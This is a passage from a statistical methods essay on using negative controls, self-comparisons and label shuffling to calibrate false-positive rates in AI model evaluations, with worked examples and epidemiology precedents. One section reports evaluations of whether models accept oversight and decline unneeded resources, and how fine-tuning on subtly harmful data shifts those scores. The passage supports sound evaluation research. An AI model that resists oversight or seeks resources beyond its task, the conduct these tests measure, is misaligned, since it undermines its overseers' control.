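When there is no real difference, a convincing result is about as surprising as a correct guess among N equally likely options, where N is one divided by the false-positive rate. A 1% test would have 100 options if its actual false-positive rate were 1%. The invented sweep's measured rate of 5% gives 20 options, with an interval from about 7 to 58. If the test has 66% power to detect a real 6-point difference, a convincing result is about 13 times as likely with that difference as with no difference, compared with 66 times if the false-positive rate were 1%.

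Searching across analyses further reduces the number of effective options, for the same reason that a sweep multiplies false positives. Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example with 20 independent analyses, each with a 2% chance of a convincing result when the target is absent. The chance that the best of them is convincing is $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33%. A shallow control, which removes the target but runs only one fixed analysis, would give 50 effective options, whereas repeating the whole search on independent data would give three. The data must be independent to prevent leakage, in which information about the right answers enters the analysis, for example through a scoring rule tuned on the test items.

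In the invented sweep, the search also includes choosing which comparison to report. The 60 controls measure the false-positive rate for one comparison, so the analyst still has to correct for having made 40. Alternatively, the analyst can treat an entire sweep of 40 known negatives as a single control and record its smallest p-value. This needs no further correction because each control already includes the selection. At a false-positive rate of 5% per comparison, 87% of these null sweeps would contain something to report, leaving only 1.15 effective options. But 60 controls of this kind would take 2,400 comparisons, so most analysts will prefer single-comparison controls and a correction.

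In practice, running the control is more useful than calculating the effect of a search. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the number of analyses has no unique value unless someone can list every analysis the researcher might have tried. Repeating the search on a control doesn't require that list, but the search must follow a rule. A researcher who read through transcripts and pursued whatever looked odd may be unable to repeat that process on the controls.

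The measured false-positive rate is also specific to the kind of absence the control tested. For example, a rate of 5% for new items on familiar behaviours may not apply to an unfamiliar behaviour. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want researchers to report what the control left out and at what level they measured the rate, along with the rate itself.

### How many controls are enough?

Forty controls with no significant results might seem to prove that a procedure is sound. They don't, because a procedure with a false-positive rate of 5% would pass that check 13% of the time. The upper 95% limit on the rate is the value of $r$ at which 40 non-significant results would have a probability of only 5%:

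$$(1-r)^{40} = 0.05, \qquad r = 1-0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%$$

If no control gives a significant result, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is approximately three divided by the number of controls. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, the analyst would need 299 controls with no significant results.

Small sets of controls also often miss an inflated false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of three or more significant results among 60 controls would be only 58%.

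Counting significant controls also discards information. It treats a control that barely passed the cut-off the same as one that passed by a wide margin. The empirical p-value uses the size of each control's test statistic instead:

$$p_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1+\text{number of controls at least as extreme as the result}}{1+\text{number of controls}}$$

If the real comparison has no effect and is otherwise like the controls, its test statistic is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 60 controls there are 61 possible ranks, so the chance that it is more extreme than every control is 1 in 61. The ones in the formula count the real comparison itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

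Suppose one of the 60 controls differs from its baseline by three standard errors or more, in either direction. The hypothetical result then has an empirical p-value of 2/61, or 0.033, compared with the original 0.0027. If no control were that extreme, the p-value would be 1/61, or 0.016. This is the lowest value 60 controls can give, so no result can have an empirical p-value below 1%, however large the real difference is.

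| Number of controls | Smallest possible empirical p-value | Upper 95% limit on the false-positive rate if none is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 14% |
| 40 | 0.024 | 7% |
| 60 | 0.016 | 5% |
| 99 | 0.010 | 3% |
| 299 | 0.003 | 1% |
| 799 | 0.00125 | 0.4% |
| 3,999 | 0.00025 | 0.07% |

A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons requires a p-value of 0.00125 or less for significance at 5%, or 0.00025 or less at 1%. The analyst would need at least 799 controls for the 5% level or 3,999 for the 1% level, and the result would have to be more extreme than all of them. Running 799 controls might be feasible with automatic scoring, but not if the controls need careful construction or human scoring.

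Fitting a smooth distribution to the controls can give smaller p-values than the number of controls would otherwise allow. *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* applies this idea to the search for clusters of disease on a map. With randomised maps alone, every cluster more extreme than any in those maps gets the same p-value. A fitted Gumbel distribution, which describes how the largest of many values behaves, can distinguish between very small p-values with only 100 randomised maps. The extra precision depends on an assumed shape for the tail, where there are few or no data to check it.

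### Calibrating a result with a fitted error distribution

Empirical calibration fits a distribution to the controls' errors and then tests the real result against it. The method separates random error, which comes from the limited number of items, from systematic error, such as that caused by a judge that treats two models differently. Either can make a control's measured difference nonzero.

Let $y_i$ be the measured difference for control $i$, $s_i$ its standard error and $b_i$ its systematic error. The true effect is zero for every control. The method assumes that each control's systematic error comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that random error then varies around it:

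$$b_i \sim N(\mu,\tau^2), \qquad y_i \sim N(b_i,s_i^2)$$

Nobody observes $b_i$ directly, but combining the two statements removes it:

$$y_i \sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2+s_i^2)$$

The analyst then finds the values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ under which the controls' measured differences are most probable.

Suppose each control in the invented sweep has a standard error of 2 points. With random error alone, the measured differences would average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they instead average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the systematic error has a mean of 1 point and, because the variances add, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.5^2-2^2} = 1.5$ points. With both kinds of error, about 5% of controls would pass the ordinary 1% cut-off, in line with the three significant results out of 60.

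If the 6-point result has no real effect behind it and its systematic error comes from the same distribution, the calibrated test statistic is

$$z_{\text{cal}} = \frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}} = \frac{6-1}{\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2}} = 2.0$$

The two-sided p-value is 0.046 before correction for 40 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would raise it to 1, compared with 0.108 for the uncalibrated result.

OHDSI's software guide, *Empirical calibration of p-values*, describes a calibrated p-value as one that accounts for both systematic and random error. Like any p-value, it isn't the probability that the result is false.

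The values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ are uncertain. With 60 controls, a 95% interval for $\tau$ runs from about 0.7 to 2.3 points. If the mean stays at 1, the calibrated p-value would be about 0.02 at the lower end of that interval and 0.10 at the upper end. Reporting only 0.046 therefore implies too much precision.

Adding items helps less than it would in an ordinary test. If the analyst ran 8,000 items and the difference stayed at 6 points, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the calibrated p-value to about 0.0016. Even with unlimited items, the p-value for a 6-point difference could not fall below about 0.0009, because the systematic error would still be uncertain. A difference between about −2.9 and 4.9 points could not be significant at the 1% level, however many items were run. To detect a smaller effect, the analyst would have to improve the measurement itself.

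Calibration can also make a result look stronger. If the controls had averaged −1 point instead of +1, the numerator would be 7 and the calibrated p-value would be 0.005. That p-value would be correct if the real comparison shared the controls' negative bias, but since it may not, there is good reason to report the uncalibrated value too.

### Where the method comes from

In 2004, Bradley Efron proposed an empirical null distribution for studies that run thousands of tests at once. He estimated it from the bulk of the test results, assuming that nearly all of the tested effects were absent. This approach needs no separate controls, but a sweep of 40 comparisons provides little data for the estimate, and if many of the models really differed from the baseline, those differences would be treated as error. In epidemiology, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues argued in 2010 for borrowing negative controls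 from the laboratory to detect bias in studies without random assignment.

In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) used negative controls to correct p-values. Using databases of health records and insurance claims, they approximately reproduced published studies of liver injury from the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and of upper digestive tract bleeding from the antidepressant sertraline. They then ran the same analyses on other drugs, with no sign in the drug's official label, a standard reference book or the research literature that it caused the side effect being studied.

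If the p-values had been accurate, about 5% of these control drugs would have been significant at the 5% level, but the actual rates were far higher.

| Study design | Side effect | Significant controls | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of patients taking different drugs | Liver injury | 17 of 34 | 50% |
| Comparison of patients with and without the side effect | Bleeding | 33 of 46 | 72% |
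| Comparison of periods within the same patient | Bleeding | 33 of 46 | 72% |

The bias probably arises in part because doctors give drugs to people who are already ill. Sucralfate, one of the control drugs for bleeding, treats peptic ulcers, and ulcers can bleed. A database will therefore show more bleeding among people taking sucralfate even if the drug causes none.

The sertraline result looks much weaker when compared with these controls. Patients with bleeding had 2.2 times the odds of having taken the drug, with an ordinary p-value below 0.001, but many of the control drugs had odds ratios as high or higher. After calibration, about 5% of the negative controls were significant at the 5% level, as expected.

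Schuemie and colleagues also applied calibration to effect estimates from the medical literature and concluded that at least 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant. This figure is less certain than the counts in the table because it depends on assumptions about how much bias those studies had.

Even a small systematic error can cause many false positives when a dataset is large. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* compares how often people with and without a record of stress developed eight skin conditions. It also tested 22 control outcomes that stress should not affect. The typical systematic error was only about 6% in either direction, but ten of the 22 controls were significant at 0.00625, the Bonferroni cut-off for eight outcomes, compared with an expected 0.14. After calibration, none of the controls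 or skin conditions was significant. This is unsurprising for the controls, because the calibration used a distribution fitted to those same 22 outcomes, but the count before calibration is strong evidence that Bonferroni alone was not enough to prevent false positives.

### Do the controls share the real comparison's bias?

In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) object that the method depends on correctly estimating the mean and variance of the bias in the result of interest, and the controls might have a different bias. For instance, doctors may prescribe a newly marketed drug to different patients than the older drugs used as controls. In one of their simulations, the controls were strongly biased, with an average odds ratio of 3, while the drugs of interest had little bias, so calibration corrected for bias that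 those drugs mostly didn't have. They also object that calibration can make a study miss many more real effects.

Calibration can fail in the same way in the invented sweep. Suppose every control has a systematic error of 3 points but the real comparison has none. The calibrated test statistic is $(6-3)/2 = 1.5$, with a p-value of 0.13, so calibration hides what could be a real difference. Now suppose the controls are scored with an answer key and have no bias, but a judge model adds 3 points to the real comparison. Calibration leaves the p-value at 0.0027, so the artefact still appears statistically significant.

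Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues reply in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the simulations are unrealistic. They argue that no researcher would continue with an analysis whose controls all gave an odds ratio near 3, and that in their experience the bias of real controls varies widely instead of clustering around one value. A wide spread of errors among the controls is more likely to include the error in the real result. They add that the controls can have different sources of bias, as long as their errors come from a common distribution.

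Their main evidence is a leave-one-out check. They fit the error distribution to all the controls but one, use it to calibrate the p-value of the control they left out, and repeat this for each control. About 5% of the controls had calibrated p-values below 0.05, even though they included very different drugs and conditions. They recommend running this check every time. In the invented sweep, about three of the 60 controls should have calibrated p-values below 0.05.

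The check shows that the controls are exchangeable with one another, meaning that any of them can stand in for the rest, but not that they are exchangeable with the real comparison. Schuemie and colleagues concede that they have no evidence of exchangeability for drugs and outcomes outside the set of controls. Later work relies on the same assumption. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, which extends calibration to data that researchers test repeatedly as they arrive, assumes exchangeability before deriving its formula. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a similar requirement, that the controls and the outcome of interest share a causal structure.

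Schuemie and colleagues agree with their critics that calibration can hide many real effects, but they blame the biased data and study design. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, no estimated ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could reach significance after calibration, no matter how many patients the study included. After they matched patients with similar medical histories, little bias remained, and calibration barely changed the p-values. For researchers who worry most about missing an effect, they suggest keeping the calibrated p-value and choosing a looser cut-off, which at least makes the increase in false positives measurable.

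The reply makes a convincing case against trusting uncalibrated p-values, but a less convincing one for trusting any particular calibrated value, because the critics' main point is about a comparison whose true result nobody knows. An analyst running a sweep can test exchangeability a little further by leaving out a whole group of controls at a time, for example by fitting the error distribution to controls from four of the five behaviours and using it to calibrate the controls from the fifth. If far more than 5% of those then had p-values below 0.05, the systematic error would depend on the behaviour, and a distribution fitted to other behaviours would be a poor guide to the 6-point result.

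## What do comparing a model with itself and shuffling labels show?

Good known negatives can be hard to find, because the analyst has to argue for each one that the effect can't be there. Two kinds of control avoid this problem because the analyst removes any real effect by design. The analyst can compare a model with itself, so that the true difference is zero, or shuffle labels at random, so that only chance can link a property to the results. Both are possible in almost any sweep and require a second run or some extra computing.

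### A/A tests in online experiments

Companies that run websites have long compared their products with themselves. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and compares what the groups do. In an A/A test, both groups get the same version, so any significant difference is a false positive. *The A/A Test* (2020), a chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, calls these tests critical because they often fail in practice, and the failures help engineers find bugs and wrong assumptions.

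Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes a way to run hundreds of A/A tests, which compare groups that were treated identically, without running new experiments. Microsoft's software assigns users to groups with a formula that turns each user's ID into an effectively random number. Changing one setting in the formula regroups everyone, so the team can split the same stored logs many times. If the test is sound, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05. For one healthy metric, 9 of 200 splits gave a p-value below 0.05, against an expected 10.

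For another metric, all 200 p-values were close to 0.32. A logging fault had credited one user with over a million clicks, while most users had between 1 and 10. Whichever group that user is assigned to, the extra clicks raise the difference and its standard error by almost the same amount, so the difference is always about one standard error. An analyst who only counted false positives would have found none, and so would have approved a metric that could hardly ever detect a real change. Plotting all the p-values exposes the fault and requires no extra data.

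Rare events cause a different failure, because the p-value can take only a few values. When only 15 users performed an action, the split between the two groups could only be 15 to 0, 14 to 1, and so on down to 8 to 7, which gives eight possible p-values. Evaluations of rare behaviours have the same problem. An exact paired test uses only the items on which the two models differ. With seven such items, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^7$, or 0.016, so no result can be significant at the 1% level.

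In a typical Microsoft product, 10–15% of metrics failed this check, and up to 30% did in some products. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, ran 5,000 random splits for each of 50 event types logged by an app with about 2 million users. Most events passed, but several failed even after a Bonferroni correction. Rare events tended to do worse, but the correlation was only about 0.45, so a minimum event count would have been a poor substitute for running the splits.

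### Two samples of one language model

For language models, the equivalent is to ask one model the same questions twice. Kaplan did this throughout his study of drift, a change in a model's behaviour after further training, using the open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An "arm" is his term for one version of a model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons before answering. Each of 40 arms answered every question twice, in independent samples.

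The questions came in three sets. One tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. Another tested whether it accepts oversight, such as being stopped or modified by its operator. Each of these two sets had 180 questions, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 question stems. The third set had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate model classified every reply as aligned or not.

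For each arm, Kaplan subtracted one sample's rate of aligned replies from the other's and calculated a 95% interval for the difference. The true difference is zero no matter how biased the classifier is, so about two of every 40 intervals should exclude zero by chance. The last column of the table gives the range of true rates that fits each count, calculated using Wilson's method.

| Question set | Intervals that excluded zero | Plausible true rate |
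|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 2 of 40 | 1–17% |
| Oversight | 1 of 40 | 0.4–13% |
| Harmful requests | 0 of 40 | 0–9% |
| All three | 3 of 120 | 1–7% |

The combined count is good evidence that the intervals are about as reliable as their stated confidence level implies for this kind of noise. The self-interest count alone is much weaker evidence, because a procedure with a 10% false-positive rate would give two or fewer false positives about 22% of the time.

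The two self-interest samples typically differed by about 3 points, so a 3-point drop between one run before an update and one run after it would not be unusual. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gives a starker example from an earlier study of whether ways of running models more cheaply make their answers worse. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of 27 mathematics problems in one sample and 15 in the next. If the second sample had come from a cheaper version of the model, the change would have seemed to make its answers worse.

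An analyst could get the same kind of control for the invented sweep by running it again. Nine models and five evaluations would give 45 comparisons of a model with itself. If none were significant at the 1% level, the false-positive rate for this kind of noise would probably be below about 6%.

### Noise that a self-comparison leaves out

An A/A test on a website puts different people in the two groups, so the noise it measures includes differences between people. Kaplan's null test uses the same questions for both samples, so any error from the choice of questions cancels. It also tests a stricter kind of equality than a sweep usually assumes, because a model compared with itself has the same chance of an aligned answer on every question. Two different models can have equal averages while each does better on different questions, and this variation adds noise to a real comparison.

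Kaplan estimated how much it adds. He fine-tuned the models on medical advice in which a varying share of the answers was subtly harmful, and compared each with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice. He then split the variance of each comparison into three parts. He measured the classifier's part by scoring the same replies twice, and used the null test to measure the part due to randomness in the models' answers. The rest came from real differences between the models that varied from question to question.

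| Model | Harmful share of training data | Classifier | Models' randomness | Remainder | Increase in variance from related paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 75% | 16% | 84% | 0% | × 0.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 100% | 7% | 81% | 13% | × 1.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 75% | 3% | 82% | 15% | × 2.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 100% | 2% | 73% | 25% | × 3.0 |
| Llama | 75% | 2% | 96% | 1% | × 1.7 |
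| Llama | 100% | 2% | 84% | 14% | × 2.7 |

The classifier added little noise, so a better one would barely have narrowed the intervals. The earlier study found much the same. When a judge model rated the same Qwen answer twice on a seven-point scale, the random error in one rating was about 0.26 points, while the difference between ratings of two separate answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94.

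Error bars taken from a self-comparison alone omit the remainder. Where it makes up 25% of the variance, they would be 13% too small, and a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would give false positives about 9% of the time. Kaplan avoids this by calculating his intervals from 10,000 random redraws of the 30 stems, which captures differences between questions as well as randomness in the answers.

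Paraphrases can cause a larger error. If an analyst treated all 180 questions as independent, the standard error in the fourth row of the table would be about 42% too small, and a nominal 1% test would have a false-positive rate above 12%. Comparing a model with itself would probably not reveal this error. Two samples from one model differ only through independent random draws, so their differences on six paraphrases of a stem are unrelated, and the 180 questions do behave as if independent. When two different models are compared, a stem that suits one model tends to suit it in all six wordings. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the one comparison with no remainder also showed no increase in variance from paraphrasing.

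The extreme case is a model that gives the same answer every time it sees the same item. Comparing it with itself always shows a difference of zero, so the control passes without testing anything. The analyst can instead use the website method, splitting the items at random into two halves and comparing the model's rates on the two. Related items have to stay in the same half. If they are assigned individually, each half gets a similar mix, and the check doesn't show the extra noise that related items add.

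### Choosing what to repeat

Both samples in Kaplan's null test ran on the same server. When he ran the unmodified Qwen on other rented servers, its self-interest rate varied by up to about 3 points. On one, the rate was 2.8 points lower than on the first server, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points lower. A null test within one session can't detect such a shift because it affects both samples equally. Some of his comparisons were between fine-tuned models run on different servers, and he warns readers not to treat differences of up to 3 points in those as drift. He did not establish what caused the shift between servers, but when he excluded replies that took no position on the question, the 2.8-point shift shrank to 0.3 points.

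The invented sweep would have this problem if it used stored answers from the older baseline. A 3-point shift in an evaluation's scores between sessions would affect every comparison on that evaluation, giving each a 14% chance of a false positive at the 1% level. Rerunning the baseline alongside the new models and comparing its new answers with the stored ones would test for the problem directly.

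Sometimes a control needs to repeat the training, because two runs on the same data can differ when they start from different random numbers. Kaplan did this in a study of what harmful data does to a model. His repeated runs agreed within their intervals on behaviour, but agreed less well on internal readings, which measure traits such as honesty from the activity inside the model. Repeated training moved some of these readings by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while redrawing the test prompts moved them by only 1–3%. Error bars based on the prompts would therefore have been far too narrow.

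Kaplan's earlier study also used a control that runs an unchanged model through different software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) and the full model checks them, which is faster than having the full model write each one. Let $p(x)$ be the full model's probability for token $x$ and $d(x)$ the drafter's. The software accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/d(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-d(x))$. Accepted drafts and replacements together produce token $x$ with probability

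$$\min(d(x),p(x)) + \max(0,\,p(x)-d(x)) = p(x)$$

The output therefore follows the full model's distribution, apart from rounding errors, so a real difference in quality must come from a fault in the experimental setup. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like quality losses.

In the final runs it showed no clear difference for Qwen. For Llama, answers produced this way scored 0.14 points lower on the seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.01 points lower. The study had four main null readings, two for each model. At least one of four independent 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance about 19% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But on hard problems the affected answers were also much longer, averaging 1,185 tokens against 874. A further check was too imprecise to settle the matter, and Kaplan reports the difference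 as unexplained.

### How JANUS uses shuffled labels

Comparing a model with itself doesn't help an analyst who wants to know where one model's errors concentrate, for instance in long documents or indirectly worded questions. Shuffling does. In the main test of JANUS, Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions about linked tables. It got 65% wrong when finding an answer from the project name took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS is meant to determine which differences of this kind deserve to be reported, and it works as follows:

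1. List $L$ yes/no properties of the questions before looking at the errors, and divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout.
2. For each property, calculate its *lift* in the discovery set, which is the error rate among questions with the property minus the rate among the rest.
3. Make $K$ *decoys*. For each decoy, pick one of the properties at random and shuffle its yes/no labels among the questions, leaving the errors where they are.
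4. For a possible threshold $\tau$, count the real properties $R(\tau)$ and the decoys $D(\tau)$ whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
5. Estimate what share of the selected properties would be false, using the formula below, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%.
6. Check each selected property on the holdout. Report it if both groups contain enough questions, the lift has the same direction as before, and it is still at least 10 points.

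The estimate in the fifth step is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}$$

A decoy has as many yes labels as the property it came from, but any association between those labels and the errors is due to chance. The share of decoys that pass, $D/K$, therefore estimates how often a property with no real effect would pass. Multiplying this by the number of properties, $L$, gives the expected number of false selections, and dividing by the number of properties that pass, $R$, gives the estimated share of selections that are false. Suppose five of 41 properties and one of 100 decoys pass a threshold. The estimate is $0.41/5$, or 8%, which is acceptable. If only two properties passed, it would be 21%, and JANUS would reject that threshold.

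JANUS confirmed six properties in the table-lookup test. Five involved the longer chain of lookups, alone or combined with other difficulties, so they are closer to one finding than to five. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. JANUS confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks, LongBench v2 and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs.

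### How often does JANUS report a false pattern?

If no decoy reaches a threshold, the estimated share of false selections is zero, even though another set of decoys might have reached it. Repantis and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness by running JANUS on data with no patterns. They left every property unchanged, shuffled the errors separately within the discovery set and the holdout, and applied JANUS with fresh decoys. They repeated this 50,000 times for each of their three tests, which they call audits. For comparison, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, followed by the same holdout check.

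| Audit | Properties | Decoys | Any discovery, JANUS | Any discovery, Benjamini–Hochberg | Any confirmed finding, JANUS | Any confirmed finding, Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

When the data contain no real patterns, the false discovery rate equals the chance of making at least one discovery. On LongBench v2, JANUS's rate was more than twice the 10% that its threshold might suggest. The holdout check removed well over half of the false reports, but JANUS still confirmed a false pattern about six times as often as Benjamini–Hochberg did.

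Simple counting explains most of the 23%. A property passes the screen if its lift is larger than that of all 100 decoys. When no patterns exist, properties and decoys are alike, so the chance that the largest of the 141 lifts belongs to one of the 41 properties is 41/141, or 29%. The observed 23% is somewhat lower, probably because the properties overlap and lifts often tie in samples this small.

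More decoys should therefore help, and Repantis and colleagues confirmed that they do in a separate set of 50,000 replays for LongBench v2.

| Number of decoys | Any discovery | Any confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% |

The improvement slows after 200 because the rule becomes less strict. With 500 decoys, one decoy above the threshold adds only 0.082 to the expected number of false selections, so a single property can pass even if one decoy scores higher. Decoys require no new answers from the model, so there is little reason to use only 100. However, Repantis and colleagues warn that their results do not show that any number is generally safe.

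### Decoys and ordinary permutation tests

A permutation test compares a result with what random reshuffling of the data would produce. For a yes/no property, the analyst can calculate the effect of every possible shuffle exactly and needs no decoys. Suppose $n$ questions include $E$ errors, and $m$ questions have the property. If the labels are shuffled at random, the number of errors among those $m$ questions follows a hypergeometric distribution. The exact p-value is the total probability of all counts that give a lift at least as large as the observed one. Benjamini–Hochberg can then correct for the number of properties.

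Repantis and colleagues ran both methods on the same data and concluded that decoys showed no advantage over standard permutation tests. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six properties as JANUS in the table-lookup audit and, like JANUS, none on the two benchmarks. The replays suggest that the standard method is better for audits like these, since it made the same selections and gave fewer false reports when no patterns existed.

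What is shuffled still matters for some tests. JANUS shuffles each property separately, which destroys the overlap between properties. Shuffling the errors once and recalculating every lift preserves it. Both methods give the same expected number of properties above a fixed threshold, but the typical size of the largest lift differs, so a max-T test requires a shuffle that preserves the overlap.

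Both kinds of shuffle also assume that each error could equally well have fallen on any question. That assumption fails when questions come in clusters, such as ten questions about one passage. If the property belongs to the passage, as length does, shuffling labels question by question scatters them across passages and produces smaller lifts than chance really would. The analyst has to shuffle the labels of whole passages instead.

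Decoys have a longer history in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Researchers identify proteins by matching measurements of their fragments against a database, and some matches are accidental. In the target-decoy method, which Elias and Gygi set out in a 2007 paper, they add false protein sequences to the search. Any match to a false sequence must be wrong, so the number of these matches indicates how many matches to real sequences are also wrong. In 2015, Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs, a similar method for choosing the variables that help explain an outcome. Each variable gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no additional connection to the outcome.

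These methods have formal guarantees under their own assumptions. JANUS borrows the idea of manufactured comparisons but doesn't have the guarantees. One version of the knockoff method adds one to the count of artificial variables that pass, so the estimate can't be zero. With the same change, JANUS could never select fewer than five of 41 properties using 100 decoys, because the one added to the count would alone contribute 0.41 expected false selections.

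### Artefacts that pass both controls

Shuffling gives a quick check on the 6-point difference in the invented sweep. On 102 of the 500 items, only one of the two models shows the behaviour, and on 66 of those it is the newer model. If the analyst swaps the two models' names at random on each item, a gap at least as wide appears in about 0.4% of shuffles. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for this comparison on its own, but the analyst would still need the max-T rule to allow for the other 39. Running each model twice would also check how much the answers vary at random. Both models would presumably pass, with rates near 30% in each run for the newer model and near 24% for the baseline.

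Those results would be the same if the whole gap came from the judge, as in the earlier example where it wrongly flagged more of the newer model's clean answers than of the baseline's. When a model is compared with itself, the judge makes the same kind of mistake equally often in both samples, so the mistakes cancel. Shuffling tests only whether the judge's marks are related to the models' names, and they are, because the judge wrongly flags the newer model more often.

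Kaplan argues that a classifier's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. His data show how this condition can fail. The classifier had to label every reply, including those that misunderstood the question and took no position. With reasoning off, Qwen appeared 5.0 points more aligned on self-interest after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.4. Excluding the replies that took no position reduced the gain to 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 7.0. The null test could not have detected this error, because two samples from the same arm contain such replies about equally often. Only a control that compares two different models on something neither could really do can reveal this kind of error.

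## What happens when evaluations are run where the effect cannot exist, and when do such controls mislead?

Researchers have built controls that compare different things when the claimed effect is known to be absent. These controls cover tests of bias, personality, essay quality, mathematical training and the inner workings of networks. In many of them, the usual analysis still showed an effect.

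### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A common way to look for bias is to change one detail of a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical questions that each describe a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while rewording one sentence without changing the gender did so 14.1% of the time. The difference is about seven answers out of 919, but without the rewording test, the 14.9% would have looked like a serious bias.

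Any edit that changes the gender in a prompt also changes its text, and changes in text affect a language model's output. The reworded prompt shows how large that effect is without a change in gender.

How much the analyst rewords also matters. On 100 other patient descriptions, a small Llama model changed about 6% of its answers on whether the patient could manage at home when 5% of the tokens were different, and 14% when 60% were different. A gender swap often alters only a few words, so comparing it with a full rewrite could hide a real bias, while comparing a long edit with a very short rewording could suggest a bias that doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model reword each prompt until it had changed about the same share of tokens as the edit they were testing.

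They used this control to recheck MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that models react to a patient's gender and style of writing. They tested four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding expressive language) with three treatment questions, two models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12. All five were for expressive language and the smaller model, and none of the gender tests were significant. If there were no real effects, the ten groups would produce about half a false positive in total on average, so the reaction to expressive language is probably real, although the five tests overlap heavily.

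Using repeated answers to the same prompt as the only control would have led to a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each prompt to measure random variation. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not show more change than rewording did.

A control this demanding might hide every real effect, so Yang and colleagues included a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more than after rewording. As a known-negative control, they added one year to the patient's age and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and the fifth gave a p-value of 0.046, which is unremarkable among five tests.

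The method also found a known bias in a different task, where models read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The shift was too small to change many answers. For the larger of the two models, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did, but 4,472 biographies were enough to detect the difference.

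Gender could still affect medical answers despite these results. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 descriptions, so they could easily miss a modest effect. Rewording may also change the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect.

Comparing the number of changed answers also ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a gender swap changes 15 of 100 treatment decisions, all from "treat" to "don't treat", while rewording changes 15 in both directions about equally. The rates are the same, but only the gender swap leaves 15 fewer patients treated. Yang and colleagues recommend a regression that estimates the direction of the change when the analyst has a particular bias in mind, as they did for the biographies.

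### Personality scores that depend on the answer format

Personality tests for language models have a similar weakness. The researcher gives the model a persona, such as a short description of a person, and asks it to answer a questionnaire in character. The scores are supposed to reflect the persona. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores also reflect the rest of the prompt.

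They gave 13 open-weight models five personas and two standard questionnaires. For each persona they varied four things that should not matter: the wording of the persona, the instructions, the wording of the question and the symbols for the answer options. Each had five versions, giving 625 equivalent prompts for every persona and question. The distribution of answers moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 steps on a five-point scale between two equivalent prompts, depending on the model and questionnaire. The instructions and the option symbols usually had the largest effects.

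Schwager and colleagues then split the variation in answers among the five parts of the prompt. If the persona explains a share $P$ and the four irrelevant parts together explain a share $A$, the artefact share is

$$\frac{A}{A+P}$$

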